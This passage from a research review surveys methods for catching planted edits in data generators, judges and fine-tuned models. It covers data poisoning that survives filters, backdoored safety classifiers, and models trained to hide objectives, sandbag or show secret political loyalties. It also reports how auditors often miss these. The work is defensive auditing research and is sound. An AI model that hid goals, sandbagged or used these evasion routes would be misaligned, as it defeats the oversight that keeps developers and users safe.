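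Results like these depend heavily on the questions. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) found that the choice of system prompt accounted for an average of 24.4% of the variation in output similarity. The figure was 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that models solve step by step, but only 1.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Most MMLU questions have one standard answer, which a model gives under almost any prompt. Reviewers of a data generator should therefore prefer open-ended tasks that leave room for a bias to show.

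Another approach is to compare whole collections of generated text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They scored each text for features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the full spread of scores, not only the average. These simple features were enough to tell the models apart. The researchers also explored injected instructions that shift the sentiment of a whole collection while each text still looks normal, which is much closer to the sabotage of a data generator than an edit that makes single answers look wrong. But their main comparisons were between different models, which probably differ far more than a generator and a copy of it with a planted edit.

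### Automatic descriptions of the difference

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* presents a method that proposes differences between two versions of a model and checks them on new prompts. The researchers tested it on 36 personas, such as one with a particular political view, and planted each by adding an instruction to a Gemini model's prompt. For each persona, they questioned both versions only on the subjects of the other 35. A language model then proposed one difference per subject from about 20 pairs of answers.

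The researchers repeated this four times for every persona, and in all 144 runs at least one confirmed description matched what they had planted. On average, 65% of the subjects produced a match. Each description cost about nine cents, so a company could easily afford to run this check on every prompt change. But the researchers had picked personas that show clearly in open-ended text, and they knew which description to look for. A blue team would receive about 35 confirmed descriptions, roughly a third of them of a related but less specific trait, and would have to decide which one should raise an alarm.

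The method also found unintended effects. After researchers edited ten facts inside a Llama model, its answers drifted towards Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, even on unrelated subjects. Some of the edited facts concerned that region. Results on a conventional test that looked only at "yes" and "no" answers barely changed. With another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, the method confirmed no differences on 135 sets of questions about personality and values, but about ten differences on 50 sets of prompts about named people and things. Reviewers who used only the personality questions would have concluded that nothing else had changed.

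*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* comes closer to the problem of an edit that hides behind a larger change. The researchers compared a model that others had trained on risky financial advice with the original model on ordinary user requests. The trained model's answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496 in the original. Two automatic methods still found the harmful advice, which appeared in only 3.4% of the answers later used to check this finding. This is encouraging for the Tellworth case, where the declared change also makes answers shorter, but harmful advice is much more noticeable than a sensible-sounding mention of a toaster company.

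In the same study, both methods missed one model's assumption that its user was a woman. The model never stated the assumption in response to the researchers' prompts, and both methods instead reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed. These were real side effects of the training, but a busy reviewer could easily mistake them for the whole difference and stop looking.

### Picking the altered twin

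*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) set up the comparison as a game. A red team trained two similar models, one with a hidden undesirable behaviour, and a blue team had to identify that model using hints from the red team. Because every pair contains exactly one altered model, a blue team that guesses will be right half the time, and it can't raise a false alarm over a clean pair. The share of correct picks is therefore more like an AUROC than a detection rate.

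The first round used small image classifiers. The altered twin labelled almost any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. On ordinary pictures, the twins' accuracy differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average, so standard test scores were of little use. The blue team tried several other methods:

- Computing tiny distortions that push a classifier towards mistakes, then measuring how badly each twin coped, picked the right twin 82% of the time.
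- Marking the pixels that most influenced each decision was right for 11 of 15 pairs. Guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time.
- Comparing the features that the twins had learned internally was right for 9 of 15 pairs, which guessing would equal or beat 30% of the time.
- Adding random noise to the pictures was right 58% of the time, and a search for directions inside the model that most changed its output was right 43% of the time.

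The blue team learned from one hint that trucks were overrepresented in the altered twin's training data. When it applied the distortion method to trucks alone, it picked the right twin every time, but it still couldn't reconstruct the red triangle. The method also made no mistakes in the second round, but there the planted difference was how well the twins resisted such distortions, which the method measures directly.

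Balappanawar and colleagues found few ways to apply these techniques to language models. They played four rounds with language models and report what the blue team noticed, but not how often it was right. In the round most like the Tellworth example, the red team trained a model to promote Tide, a brand of laundry detergent. On benchmarks, the only apparent difference was that one twin was worse at geography. When the blue team chatted with the models about subjects suggested by a hint, it found invented companies with Tide-themed names in the replies, and prompts with emojis triggered promotions of the brand.

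Hints also helped in other rounds. The blue team discovered that one model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter only after a strong hint, by comparing the probability each twin assigned to a list of book titles. In a round about false medical cures, a hint led the blue team to ask for stories about cancer patients, and one twin's stories had suspiciously happy endings. The team never worked out the full behaviour, but it could identify the altered twin because the red team had accidentally left extra components in that model alone. In the round with a hidden system message, the blue team needed no hint and tricked the model into revealing the full instructions.

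These results fit the earlier calculation, in which a reviewer who guessed the topic of an edit needed far fewer conversations. In a real review nobody supplies the hint, so reviewers have to find it elsewhere, most obviously in the material behind the change.

### Reading the training data as well

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples the customer supplies. A malicious customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the customer's dataset and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

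The test set contained eight published attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. In every attack, each training example looked harmless on its own, so ordinary content filters passed the data. Some attacks taught the model to answer harmful requests in a cipher, while others hid the behaviour behind a trigger or mixed a few bad examples in with many good ones. The agent audited each job 20 times with each set of tools.

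| What the agent could do | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Read the dataset | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Read the dataset and question both models | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| The same, and adapt the harmful requests to the suspected attack | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All of these, with a summary of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 0.811 | 56.2% |

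Questioning the original and altered models without knowing what to look for was barely better than guessing. Reading the dataset helped far more, and the largest gain came when the agent used it to design tests. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples and asked both models an encoded question about making a bomb. The altered model answered, while the original couldn't interpret the question. Comparison can work very well once a reviewer knows what to test. For a data generator, the equivalent of the dataset would be the text of the declared change, the files around it and any data that went into a new model.

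More tools didn't always help. With everything available, the agent caught 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate but only 6.2% when no false alarms were allowed. There were 100 audits of clean cases, so a single clean audit with a high score accounts for the difference. Pooling several audits gave a steadier result. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit the same job and an eleventh review their findings. With access only to the dataset and the two models, this arrangement caught 49.4% of attacks without a false alarm, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

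A detection rate of about half is good for attacks that content filters miss, but the false-alarm rate is less certain than 100 clean audits would suggest, because those audits covered only five jobs. The agent might have raised a false alarm every time on a sixth harmless job. Some of the false alarms were also partly justified. For example, a model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally stopped refusing harmful requests, although nobody had intended this. Anyone scoring a planted-edit exercise will face similar cases, since a legitimate change to a generator can also do accidental damage.

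The attackers in this study knew about content filters but had not prepared for this agent. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, though they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. The agent was also looking for models that would help with harmful requests. A generator that quietly favours one toaster manufacturer would refuse such requests as firmly as before, so testing it with the standard set of them would not reveal the bias.

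### Looking inside the two models

If the edit changed the model's weights, reviewers can compare the two versions' activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) as well as their outputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models trained to have a particular property, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving bad medical advice. They gave the original and altered models the same text, unrelated to the training, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. When they translated the difference into words, the words often identified the subject of the training. When they amplified the difference and added it to the altered model's activations, the model wrote text much like its training data.

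An AI agent that saw these clues and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only compare outputs did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent gave a detailed and nearly complete description for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

Internal comparison can reveal behaviour whose trigger never appears in the tests. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made thousands of models that mentioned a secret topic only after a particular code. They then trained an add-on that makes an altered model describe how it has changed. On 100 new models built from one of the base models, the descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions. An add-on trained to name the code instead failed in all 100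 cases. Add-ons also did badly on kinds of change they weren't trained on. The one trained on secret topics scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improved on this with a larger model and a wider range of training cases. Its add-on wasn't trained on cipher attacks, but when given five guesses for each of nine attacked models, it described the resulting loss of safeguards in 57.8% of guesses and at least once for seven of the models. False alarms remain a problem. The add-on reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers about two models that underperformed on purpose, and in 15.8% of its answers about similar models that didn't. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses differences in weights to monitor a model in operation. Its method caught a median of 100% of backdoor uses with few false alarms, but it can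 detect a backdoor only when someone uses it.

None of these methods would find an edit to a prompt, a filter or a sampling setting, because the weights stay the same. Planted changes to weights may also be unrealistically easy to find. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are so clear because every training example in these experiments concerns the same subject. The traces faded when they mixed in unrelated text. With as much unrelated text as planted text, no agent could reliably identify even the broad subject, although most of the models still learned much of what the researchers had planted. A saboteur who hides a few examples in a large and varied training set would get the same protection without having to add unrelated text.

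## Experiments that alter a generator or judge and inspect the results

In the Tellworth example, a hidden instruction to promote a company accompanies a legitimate request for shorter answers. *Phantom Transfer* reports an experiment with nearly the same design. The researchers had a language model write new answers, as short as possible, to the prompts in Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions with answers. For the poisoned datasets, they also gave the model a system prompt telling it to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They left out the system prompt for the clean dataset, so all the datasets contain the declared change but only the poisoned ones contain the planted edit.

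The researchers then removed any poisoned answer that openly favoured the subject. About 100 search patterns per subject caught explicit references, and an AI judge, GPT-5.1-mini, rated each answer three times. They discarded an answer if any of its ratings was above zero. The remaining answers look like a plain collection of short answers. For example, asked what an API is, the pro-UK generator wrote "A software intermediary."

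Models trained on this text picked up the preference anyway. The researchers used two generators, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and trained four models on their output: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. They asked each model 50 questions, such as "Name your favorite religion", and counted how often it named the favored subject. The models did so 51% of the time on average over 32 training runs, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data. Checking the declared change would not have revealed the poisoning, because GPT-4.1's answers to a standard set of questions shrank from an average of 273 characters to 32 after clean training and 33 after poisoned training.

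But the effect was uneven. When GPT-4.1 wrote the pro-Stalin data, no trained model named Stalin more than 2% of the time. In a further test with 30 public figures, the largest Gemma model's rate of naming the figure rose by at least ten percentage points for only 11 of them, and the effect tended to be stronger for figures the models already admired. The researchers suspect the method relies on associations models learn in their original training. If so, it would probably have little effect for an obscure company like Tellworth.

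### What the filters caught

The researchers tested 11 defences, one of which is a control that deletes a tenth of the examples at random. The two word-frequency filters delete any example containing a word that is far more common in the suspect data than in a reference dataset. One filter uses public text as the reference, and the other uses the clean twin, as a differential test requires. One AI judge first reads up to 1,000 examples and guesses what the poison might be, while the other receives a full description of the attack. In the last of the six main defences, another model rewrites every answer in new words.

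| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Clean examples flagged | Trained models that still named the subject (average rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 10% | 10% | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, public reference | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, clean twin | 4.3% to 5.4% | Not reported | 52.8% |
| AI judge without a description | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% | 53.3% |
| AI judge with a description | 1.4% to 5.8% | Not reported | 47.7% |
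| Rewriting every answer | Does not apply | Does not apply | 35.9% |

The researchers set the word-frequency threshold to target a 5% false-alarm rate, so catching about 5% of poisoned examples is probably no better than chance. The filter mostly reacted to formatting, such as blocks of computer code. The AI judge without a description did worse than chance, flagging clean examples more often than poisoned ones. This is less surprising given that the researchers had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove every answer it flagged as suspicious while they were building the poisoned data. A model not used to make the data might have caught more.

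These filters do work on cruder attacks. In a standard test where poisoned examples contain an odd trigger word, both basic versions caught every poisoned example. The word-frequency filter had a false-alarm rate of 0%, and the judge had a rate of 6%.

Four of the other five defences turn each example into a list of numbers and look for outliers. With these defences, GPT-4.1 Mini still named the subject in 30% to 82% of its answers. The fifth is a classifier trained on labelled examples of clean text and all four kinds of poison. It stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely but left the other three at 34% to 56%.

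### Filtering examples or comparing datasets

A reviewer might still have been able to tell the two datasets apart. A filter deletes individual examples, and in the main experiments every example came from the altered generator, so deleting 5% of them left 95% of the poisoned examples. Someone reviewing a change to a generator has the easier task of judging whether the outputs as a whole differ more than the declared change can explain.

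The classifier's results suggest that they do. *Phantom Transfer* gives its accuracy as roughly 30% in one place and 40% in another, and guessing among the five categories would be right 20% of the time. That is poor accuracy for sorting single answers, many of them only a few words long, but a slight difference in single answers becomes clear over thousands of them. A reviewer who can run both versions of a generator could train a similar classifier to tell old answers from new ones, without knowing what the edit concerns. If the classifier beat guessing on fresh examples, and both versions included the declared change, something other than that change would have to account for the difference. The researchers didn't try this.

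The word-frequency filter also misses much of what comparison with a clean twin could reveal. It flags words whose frequency has multiplied, so it gives little weight to a rise from 5% of answers to 6%, even though 8,160 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect it. It also ignores words that have become rarer. The search patterns for the United Kingdom included London, Shakespeare and Newton, and the researchers describe applying them only to the poisoned data, so a simple count should have shown that these names had disappeared from that dataset but not from the clean one.

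Reviewers inside a company would have a further advantage, since the defences in this experiment were applied only to the finished dataset. With access to the generator, a reviewer could ask it about religion or politics and read the answers before a filter removed any revealing ones. A few questions would probably reveal that a model had been instructed to love Catholicism. The extra filtering is also a second change to the pipeline, which a complete list of component fingerprints would expose.

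The experiment did not include human reviewers either. The researchers say the examples looked harmless to them, but they did not test whether other people would notice a pattern.

### From strings of numbers to ordinary text

The method grew out of subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a model it was obsessed with, say, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then often named cats as its favourite animal, although it had never seen the word in training.

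Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute because it trains a small add-on without changing the original weights. Its rank sets the size of the add-on. In their experiments with open models, the preference usually transferred most strongly at a middle rank, faded at lower and higher ranks, and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

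This makes the threat from number sequences look limited, but it also means that an audit using a different system prompt from the one in the training data could miss a preference that is obvious under the original prompt.

The finding's implications for ordinary text are less clear. The effect in *Phantom Transfer* passes between model families, which subliminal learning generally does not, so the cause may be different. However, *Phantom Transfer* also used LoRA for the open models, and Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models. It is still not known whether the hidden preference would survive a full training run, which is how a company would normally use a large synthetic dataset.

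*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* tested the idea with social stereotypes. The researchers weakened a generator's safety training, then gave it a system prompt that stated a stereotype as fact. They filtered out any text that mentioned the group. They measured the result with BBQ, a test in which a biased model picks a member of some group when the text gives no basis for choosing anyone. After training on stories, the bias score rose by an average of 16 to 25 points, depending on the model. Training on computer code raised it by about 8 points. These figures use the highest score each model reached during training, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effect. With mathematics, no score rose by more than 2.5 points.

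A generator makes hundreds of free choices when it writes a story, but few when it answers a mathematical problem. *Phantom Transfer* found that training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts made Gemma-3 name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for answers to moderately open prompts. A reviewer with limited time should therefore look first at the parts of a dataset where the generator had the most freedom.

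*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* also tested a generator whose safety training had not been weakened, and its data reduced bias instead of increasing it. Data from a different model family had much less effect. For one of the models, such data raised the average score by 6.6 points, compared with 19.3 for data from its own family.

The same researchers tried a way to screen whole datasets. For each example, they computed

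w = log p(answer | prompt, suspected instruction) − log p(answer | prompt)

Here p is the probability that a model assigns to the answer, measured first with a suspected instruction, such as a stereotype, in its system prompt and then without it. If the instruction shaped the data, w should tend to be higher. The test averaged w over the dataset for the suspected instruction and for each of 20 harmless sentences with the same grammar. It raised an alarm if the suspected instruction scored more than three standard deviations above the harmless sentences' average.

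This method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with a religious stereotype but only one of six with a gender stereotype, and it generally did better where the data had a stronger effect on the trained model. With only 12 neutral datasets, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%. The method also needs a model from the generator's family and a good guess at the instruction. A company reviewing its own generator would have the model but would have to get the guess from somewhere else. Even so, the result shows that bias can be detected across many examples even when each one passes every individual check.

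### Questioning the trained models

Reviewers who miss poisoned data may still find its effects in the trained model. *Phantom Transfer* audited four models trained on pro-Reagan data by asking them direct questions, such as "What's your favorite thing?", and having GPT-5 judge whether something was off. GPT-5 raised an alarm in every audit of the altered models and in 30% of audits of a clean one, but it seldom identified the cause. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of audits of one altered model, 30% of audits of another and no audits of the other two. Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds longer conversations with a model, gave the altered models and the clean one similar scores.

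In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied models that hide their preference better. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, in favour of one politician, but only when a user already showed extreme views and wanted to help that politician. Otherwise, the models were meant to refuse or behave normally. The models encouraged such acts in about 70% of the test conversations that met the condition, and almost never did so for supporters of other politicians.

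The training data for these models consisted mostly of poisoned conversations. Lamerton and Roger also trained a fourth model without examples of when to refuse, and three more on larger datasets of mostly ordinary chats, with poisoned conversations making up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. They audited all seven models with five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the start of the model's answer for it, and varied how much the auditor knew. The table pools the results from the five techniques.

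| What the auditor knew | Loyalty exposed in the four main models | Loyalty exposed in the three diluted models |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0 of 600 | 0 of 450 |
| The politician, but not what activates the loyalty | 29 of 600 (4.8%) | 2 of 450 (0.4%) |

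Knowing the politician's name helped more than knowing the condition, but most attempts still failed. When auditors knew both, they exposed the mid-sized model's loyalty in 18% of attempts. The same audit appeared to find loyalty to four other politicians in 4% to 8% of attempts, so this result includes some false alarms.

Reading the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5. The model had no description of the attack and no clean dataset for comparison.

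| Poisoned share of the data | Loyal behaviour when the condition was met | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

The last column allows a rough estimate of the detection rate. The three samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to between a third and a half of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Its flags became less reliable at lower fractions mainly because the samples contained fewer poisoned conversations. All of these rates are very uncertain because the counts are so small.

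Inspection worked here because every poisoned conversation contains the behaviour it teaches. A reader who finds an assistant explaining how to carry out political violence doesn't need a clean version to know that something is wrong. In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, no single answer is wrong. One of the pro-UK answers that the best-informed judge did flag gives "Tea. Rain." as two examples of a liquid. That answer is correct, and it is evidence of poisoning only if tea turns up more often than it should. Lamerton and Roger warn that subtler data could evade their monitor.

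The trained models differ in the opposite way. Direct questions revealed that something was off in the pro-Reagan models but not in the secretly loyal ones. A saboteur could combine the two advantages, as *Phantom Transfer* shows with models that favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. Neither the best-informed AI judge nor rewriting every answer removed the effect from the data. Direct questions raised alarms in 20%, 10%, 80% and 0% of audits of the four models, compared with 10% for a clean model, and never identified the trigger. To catch this kind of sabotage, reviewers would have to rely on reading the generator's instructions or comparing its outputs in bulk.

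### Altered judges

A saboteur can also corrupt the model that checks the generator's work, without touching the generator. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, altered a constitutional classifier, a type of safety classifier that Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests. These classifiers learn from synthetic examples that a language model writes from a list of rules. They guard chatbots and don't select training data, but a data filter trained the same way could have the same weakness.

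The researchers added harmful requests that contained a secret phrase and labelled them harmless. They trained classifiers on about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples, with up to 32 poisoned ones. At every size, 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the classifier pass nearly any harmful request that included the phrase, even though they made up only about one in 1,000 examples in the largest set. *Phantom Transfer* found that the poisoned share of the data mattered, not the absolute number, perhaps because a vague preference has to compete with everything else in the data while a unique phrase does not.

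Tests of the finished classifier could easily miss the change. On plain harmful requests, the altered classifiers did about as well as clean ones. They did worse when the requests were surrounded by text meant to get them past a classifier, which might have alerted a careful tester. But this gap often disappeared with other mixtures of training data. Bowers and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 with data like that behind Anthropic's internal classifier. With 32 poisoned examples, the secret phrase worked for 67 of 100 harmful requests, and with 128 it worked for all of them. Neither version did much worse than a clean one on Anthropic's own collections of attacks. Each of these results comes from a single training run. The attacks were also fixed, whereas human testers would have adapted theirs.

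Comparing the old and new classifiers' verdicts would probably not help much either, because ordinary test requests don't contain the phrase. The training data is a better place to look. As in Lamerton and Roger, each poisoned example is visibly wrong, but here they are far rarer. Someone reading examples at random would need to read about 2,950 of the 33,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

An AI monitor could read all the examples. If it caught 40% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, roughly as in the secret-loyalty study, it would flag about 13 of the 32 poisoned examples along with 660 clean ones. Only one flag in 50 would be correct, but one person could check all the flags in a day or two. Finding a single dangerous request labeled "harmless" with a strange phrase attached would justify a closer look at the rest.

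This calculation is only a guess, because Bowers and colleagues left such exhaustive reviews for future work. They also didn't study human or automated review within version control, the system that records each change to a company's files. That could be very effective when an engineer adds examples to an existing file, since a reviewer would only have to read the additions. It would help little when a generator rewrites the whole dataset each time, because every line would be new.

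Editing a judge's written rubric can bias the judge without any retraining. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, the attacker could see samples of the answers that the judge compared, but had no access to the judge's weights and could change only the rubric. An automated search produced many versions of the rubric and kept those that agreed with human preferences on a benchmark at least as well as the original did. Among these, it chose the one that did the most damage on a different set of questions. The edits cut accuracy by up to 27.9% on questions about harmlessness and up to 9.5% on questions about helpfulness. Models trained on the altered judge's choices took on its bias.

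Ding and colleagues tested three safeguards: giving the judge worked examples that match the human preferences, combining the verdicts of several judges, and checking the rubric against benchmarks from several sources. Each reduced the damage without eliminating it.

They did not test whether a reviewer would notice the difference between the old and new rubrics. With the most damaging edits, a reviewer should easily see that something has changed. A fall in accuracy of that size means that roughly a fifth or more of the judge's verdicts have flipped, so re-running both rubrics on 20 of the affected questions would almost certainly reveal at least one flipped verdict. The questions have to resemble those the judge will face in use, because the new rubric looks as good as the old one on the benchmark. An honest revision would also flip some verdicts, since that is usually its purpose. The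 reviewer would therefore have to decide which version was right in each disputed case, and whether the new mistakes lean in one direction.

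## Blind exercises with human and AI reviewers

Most of the reviewers in the experiments so far were programs. The human team in the game with twin models knew that the red team had altered one model in each pair, and received hints about how. A company's reviewers would have neither advantage. Four larger exercises, three with people and one with competing programs, come closer to a company's situation. None involved a planted edit to a data generator, but they show how well reviewers find hidden changes when they are capable and have time, tools and a reason to look.

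### One altered model and four teams

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an auditing game at Anthropic. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, whose scores guide a model's training. It first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 such flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. It then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. The model began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. The red team also trained the model to keep this objective secret. The model discussed the flaws in about 40% of its replies to questions designed to expose it before that training, and in about 3% afterwards.

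Four blue teams then investigated the model. To succeed, a team had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list more than 90% of the behaviours that had the same cause.

| What the team had | How it found the cause | Total working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training data | Inspected the model's internal features | 1.5 |
| Model weights and training data | Inspected internal features and wrote the start of the model's replies | 31 |
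| The same, but no tool for internal features | Wrote the start of the model's replies, then searched the data for keywords | 10 |
| Questions to the model only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

The tool for internal features was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into parts that people can often label. One researcher reached the fastest solution by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which features became active. One of these features also responded to documents about flaws in reward models.

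The team without this tool wrote the opening of a private-looking note in which the model listed things it should not mention, and let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which were good keywords for searching the training data. About 450 of its 4.5 million text sequences came from the invented documents.

This team never used the model's weights, so it questioned the model much as the team that failed did. Access to the data seems to explain why this team succeeded, although the team that failed also consisted of outsiders, while the others worked with Anthropic's own researchers. Without the data, the outsiders couldn't rule out that someone had simply trained the model to have each strange habit, and they named fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

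The secret was unusually easy to find in this data, however, because the documents stated it outright. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary semantic search, using the fastest researcher's sentence as the query, ranked one of the documents 20th. A hidden instruction in a generator's prompt might be just as explicit, but the training data that the generator writes might not be, as the short, harmless answers in *Phantom Transfer* showed.

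The teams also had no clean version to compare against. The rules barred them from using outside data, mainly so that they couldn't compare the altered training data with Anthropic's real data. After the game, the researchers briefly tried a method that compares a model's internals at different stages of training. It didn't help, but they didn't study it closely enough to be confident of that.

The teams also could not raise a false alarm about a clean model, because the only model in the game was altered. They did follow false leads, though. Two teams investigated why the model responded as if the year were 2025, and some auditors looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers it kept adding to its answers. In an exercise with clean cases, oddities like these could easily lead to a wrong accusation.

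### Five models, three of them clean

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well a blue team avoids such accusations. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged:

- Cedar imitated a much smaller model on many kinds of task unless its input began with a secret password.
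- Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces, its ability returned.

The other three were harmless decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a small Llama model that the red team had padded with layers that do nothing, so that it seemed larger.

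To win, the blue team of three or four people had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each clean model at most 50%. It also had to support every accusation with evidence that a referee found reasonably clear. The red team had to prove that its sandbagging was real by showing that each sandbagging model scored at least ten percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it. A clean model could score no more than five points below the model it came from.

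| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability after 160 hours without training | After another 80 hours with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. Its report recommended Cedar as the only model fit for use. The team had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts, and both methods made clean models look suspicious. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers to a set of science questions found its score of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to half. Prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised a clean model's score, which looked as if they had unlocked a hidden ability. The team also used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's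 activations. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust the probes.

The rules probably made the errors look worse, because a team that thought a model was 60% likely to be sandbagging had to report 90% to have any chance of winning. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the blue team exaggerated for this reason.

In the second phase, the team could train the models further. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct worked example from a test and measured how much the score rose. Cedar's scores jumped on many tasks, and the team changed its mind about that model. It also became less suspicious of Maple. But Baobab, a clean model, improved by ten points on the science questions, so the team kept accusing it. The team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges and dropped its correct suspicion of Oak.

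The final score was two models out of five. A team that accused all five would have scored the same. The probabilities in the table give an AUROC of 0.33 for the first phase and 0.58 for the second, but six pairs of altered and clean models are too few for either figure to be good evidence of the team's skill.

Later tests showed that a single example would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points, which would probably have convinced the team. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so much of the larger gain had nothing to do with sandbagging. Further training is a good way to restore a hidden ability, whatever the reason for the poor performance, but it produces false alarms when used to detect sabotage. It also has no obvious equivalent for a generator that favours Tellworth.

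A direct comparison could have resolved some of these cases. The blue team had one trusted model for reference, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Yew was the same model with padding. The two should have given nearly identical answers under the same settings. Yet the team members were 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, partly because they expected more from what looked like a larger model. The rules didn't allow them to work out which model each suspect came from or to compare the suspects with one another.

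The blue team had done much better in a trial game in which the red team made little effort to fool it. In 40 hours, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three clean ones. For the final game, the red team made its sandbagging models imitate a real weaker model, because a model trained from instructions to underperform had made mistakes that were obviously deliberate. The red team also chose double negatives as a distraction because it had seen them set off probes before. So a blue team's success against a red team that makes little effort is a poor guide to how it would do against a careful one.

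In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, a commentary on the games, Taylor and Bloom warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. They would have preferred several blue teams. They also found it burdensome to keep secrets within one research group and suggest that outsiders play one of the two sides.

### Twelve sabotaged research projects

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* reports a much larger set of blind reviews. A researcher at Redwood Research took ten new questions in AI safety and answered each as well as possible, then repeated nine of the projects to reach a false conclusion. The researcher made two sabotaged versions of three projects and one of each of the other six, for a total of 12 sabotaged projects and 10 honest ones.

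One project tested whether an attacker who controls only the answers in a training dataset could plant a hidden political bias. In the honest version, 200 poisoned answers among 20,000 were enough for a trigger phrase to make the trained model more conservative, even after a strict filter had removed answers with political content. In one sabotaged version, the researcher used only a less effective way to produce the poisoned answers and concluded that strict filtering defeats the attack. A company that trusted this result might stop worrying about a real weakness in its data pipeline. One of the four people who audited the project fully identified the problem.

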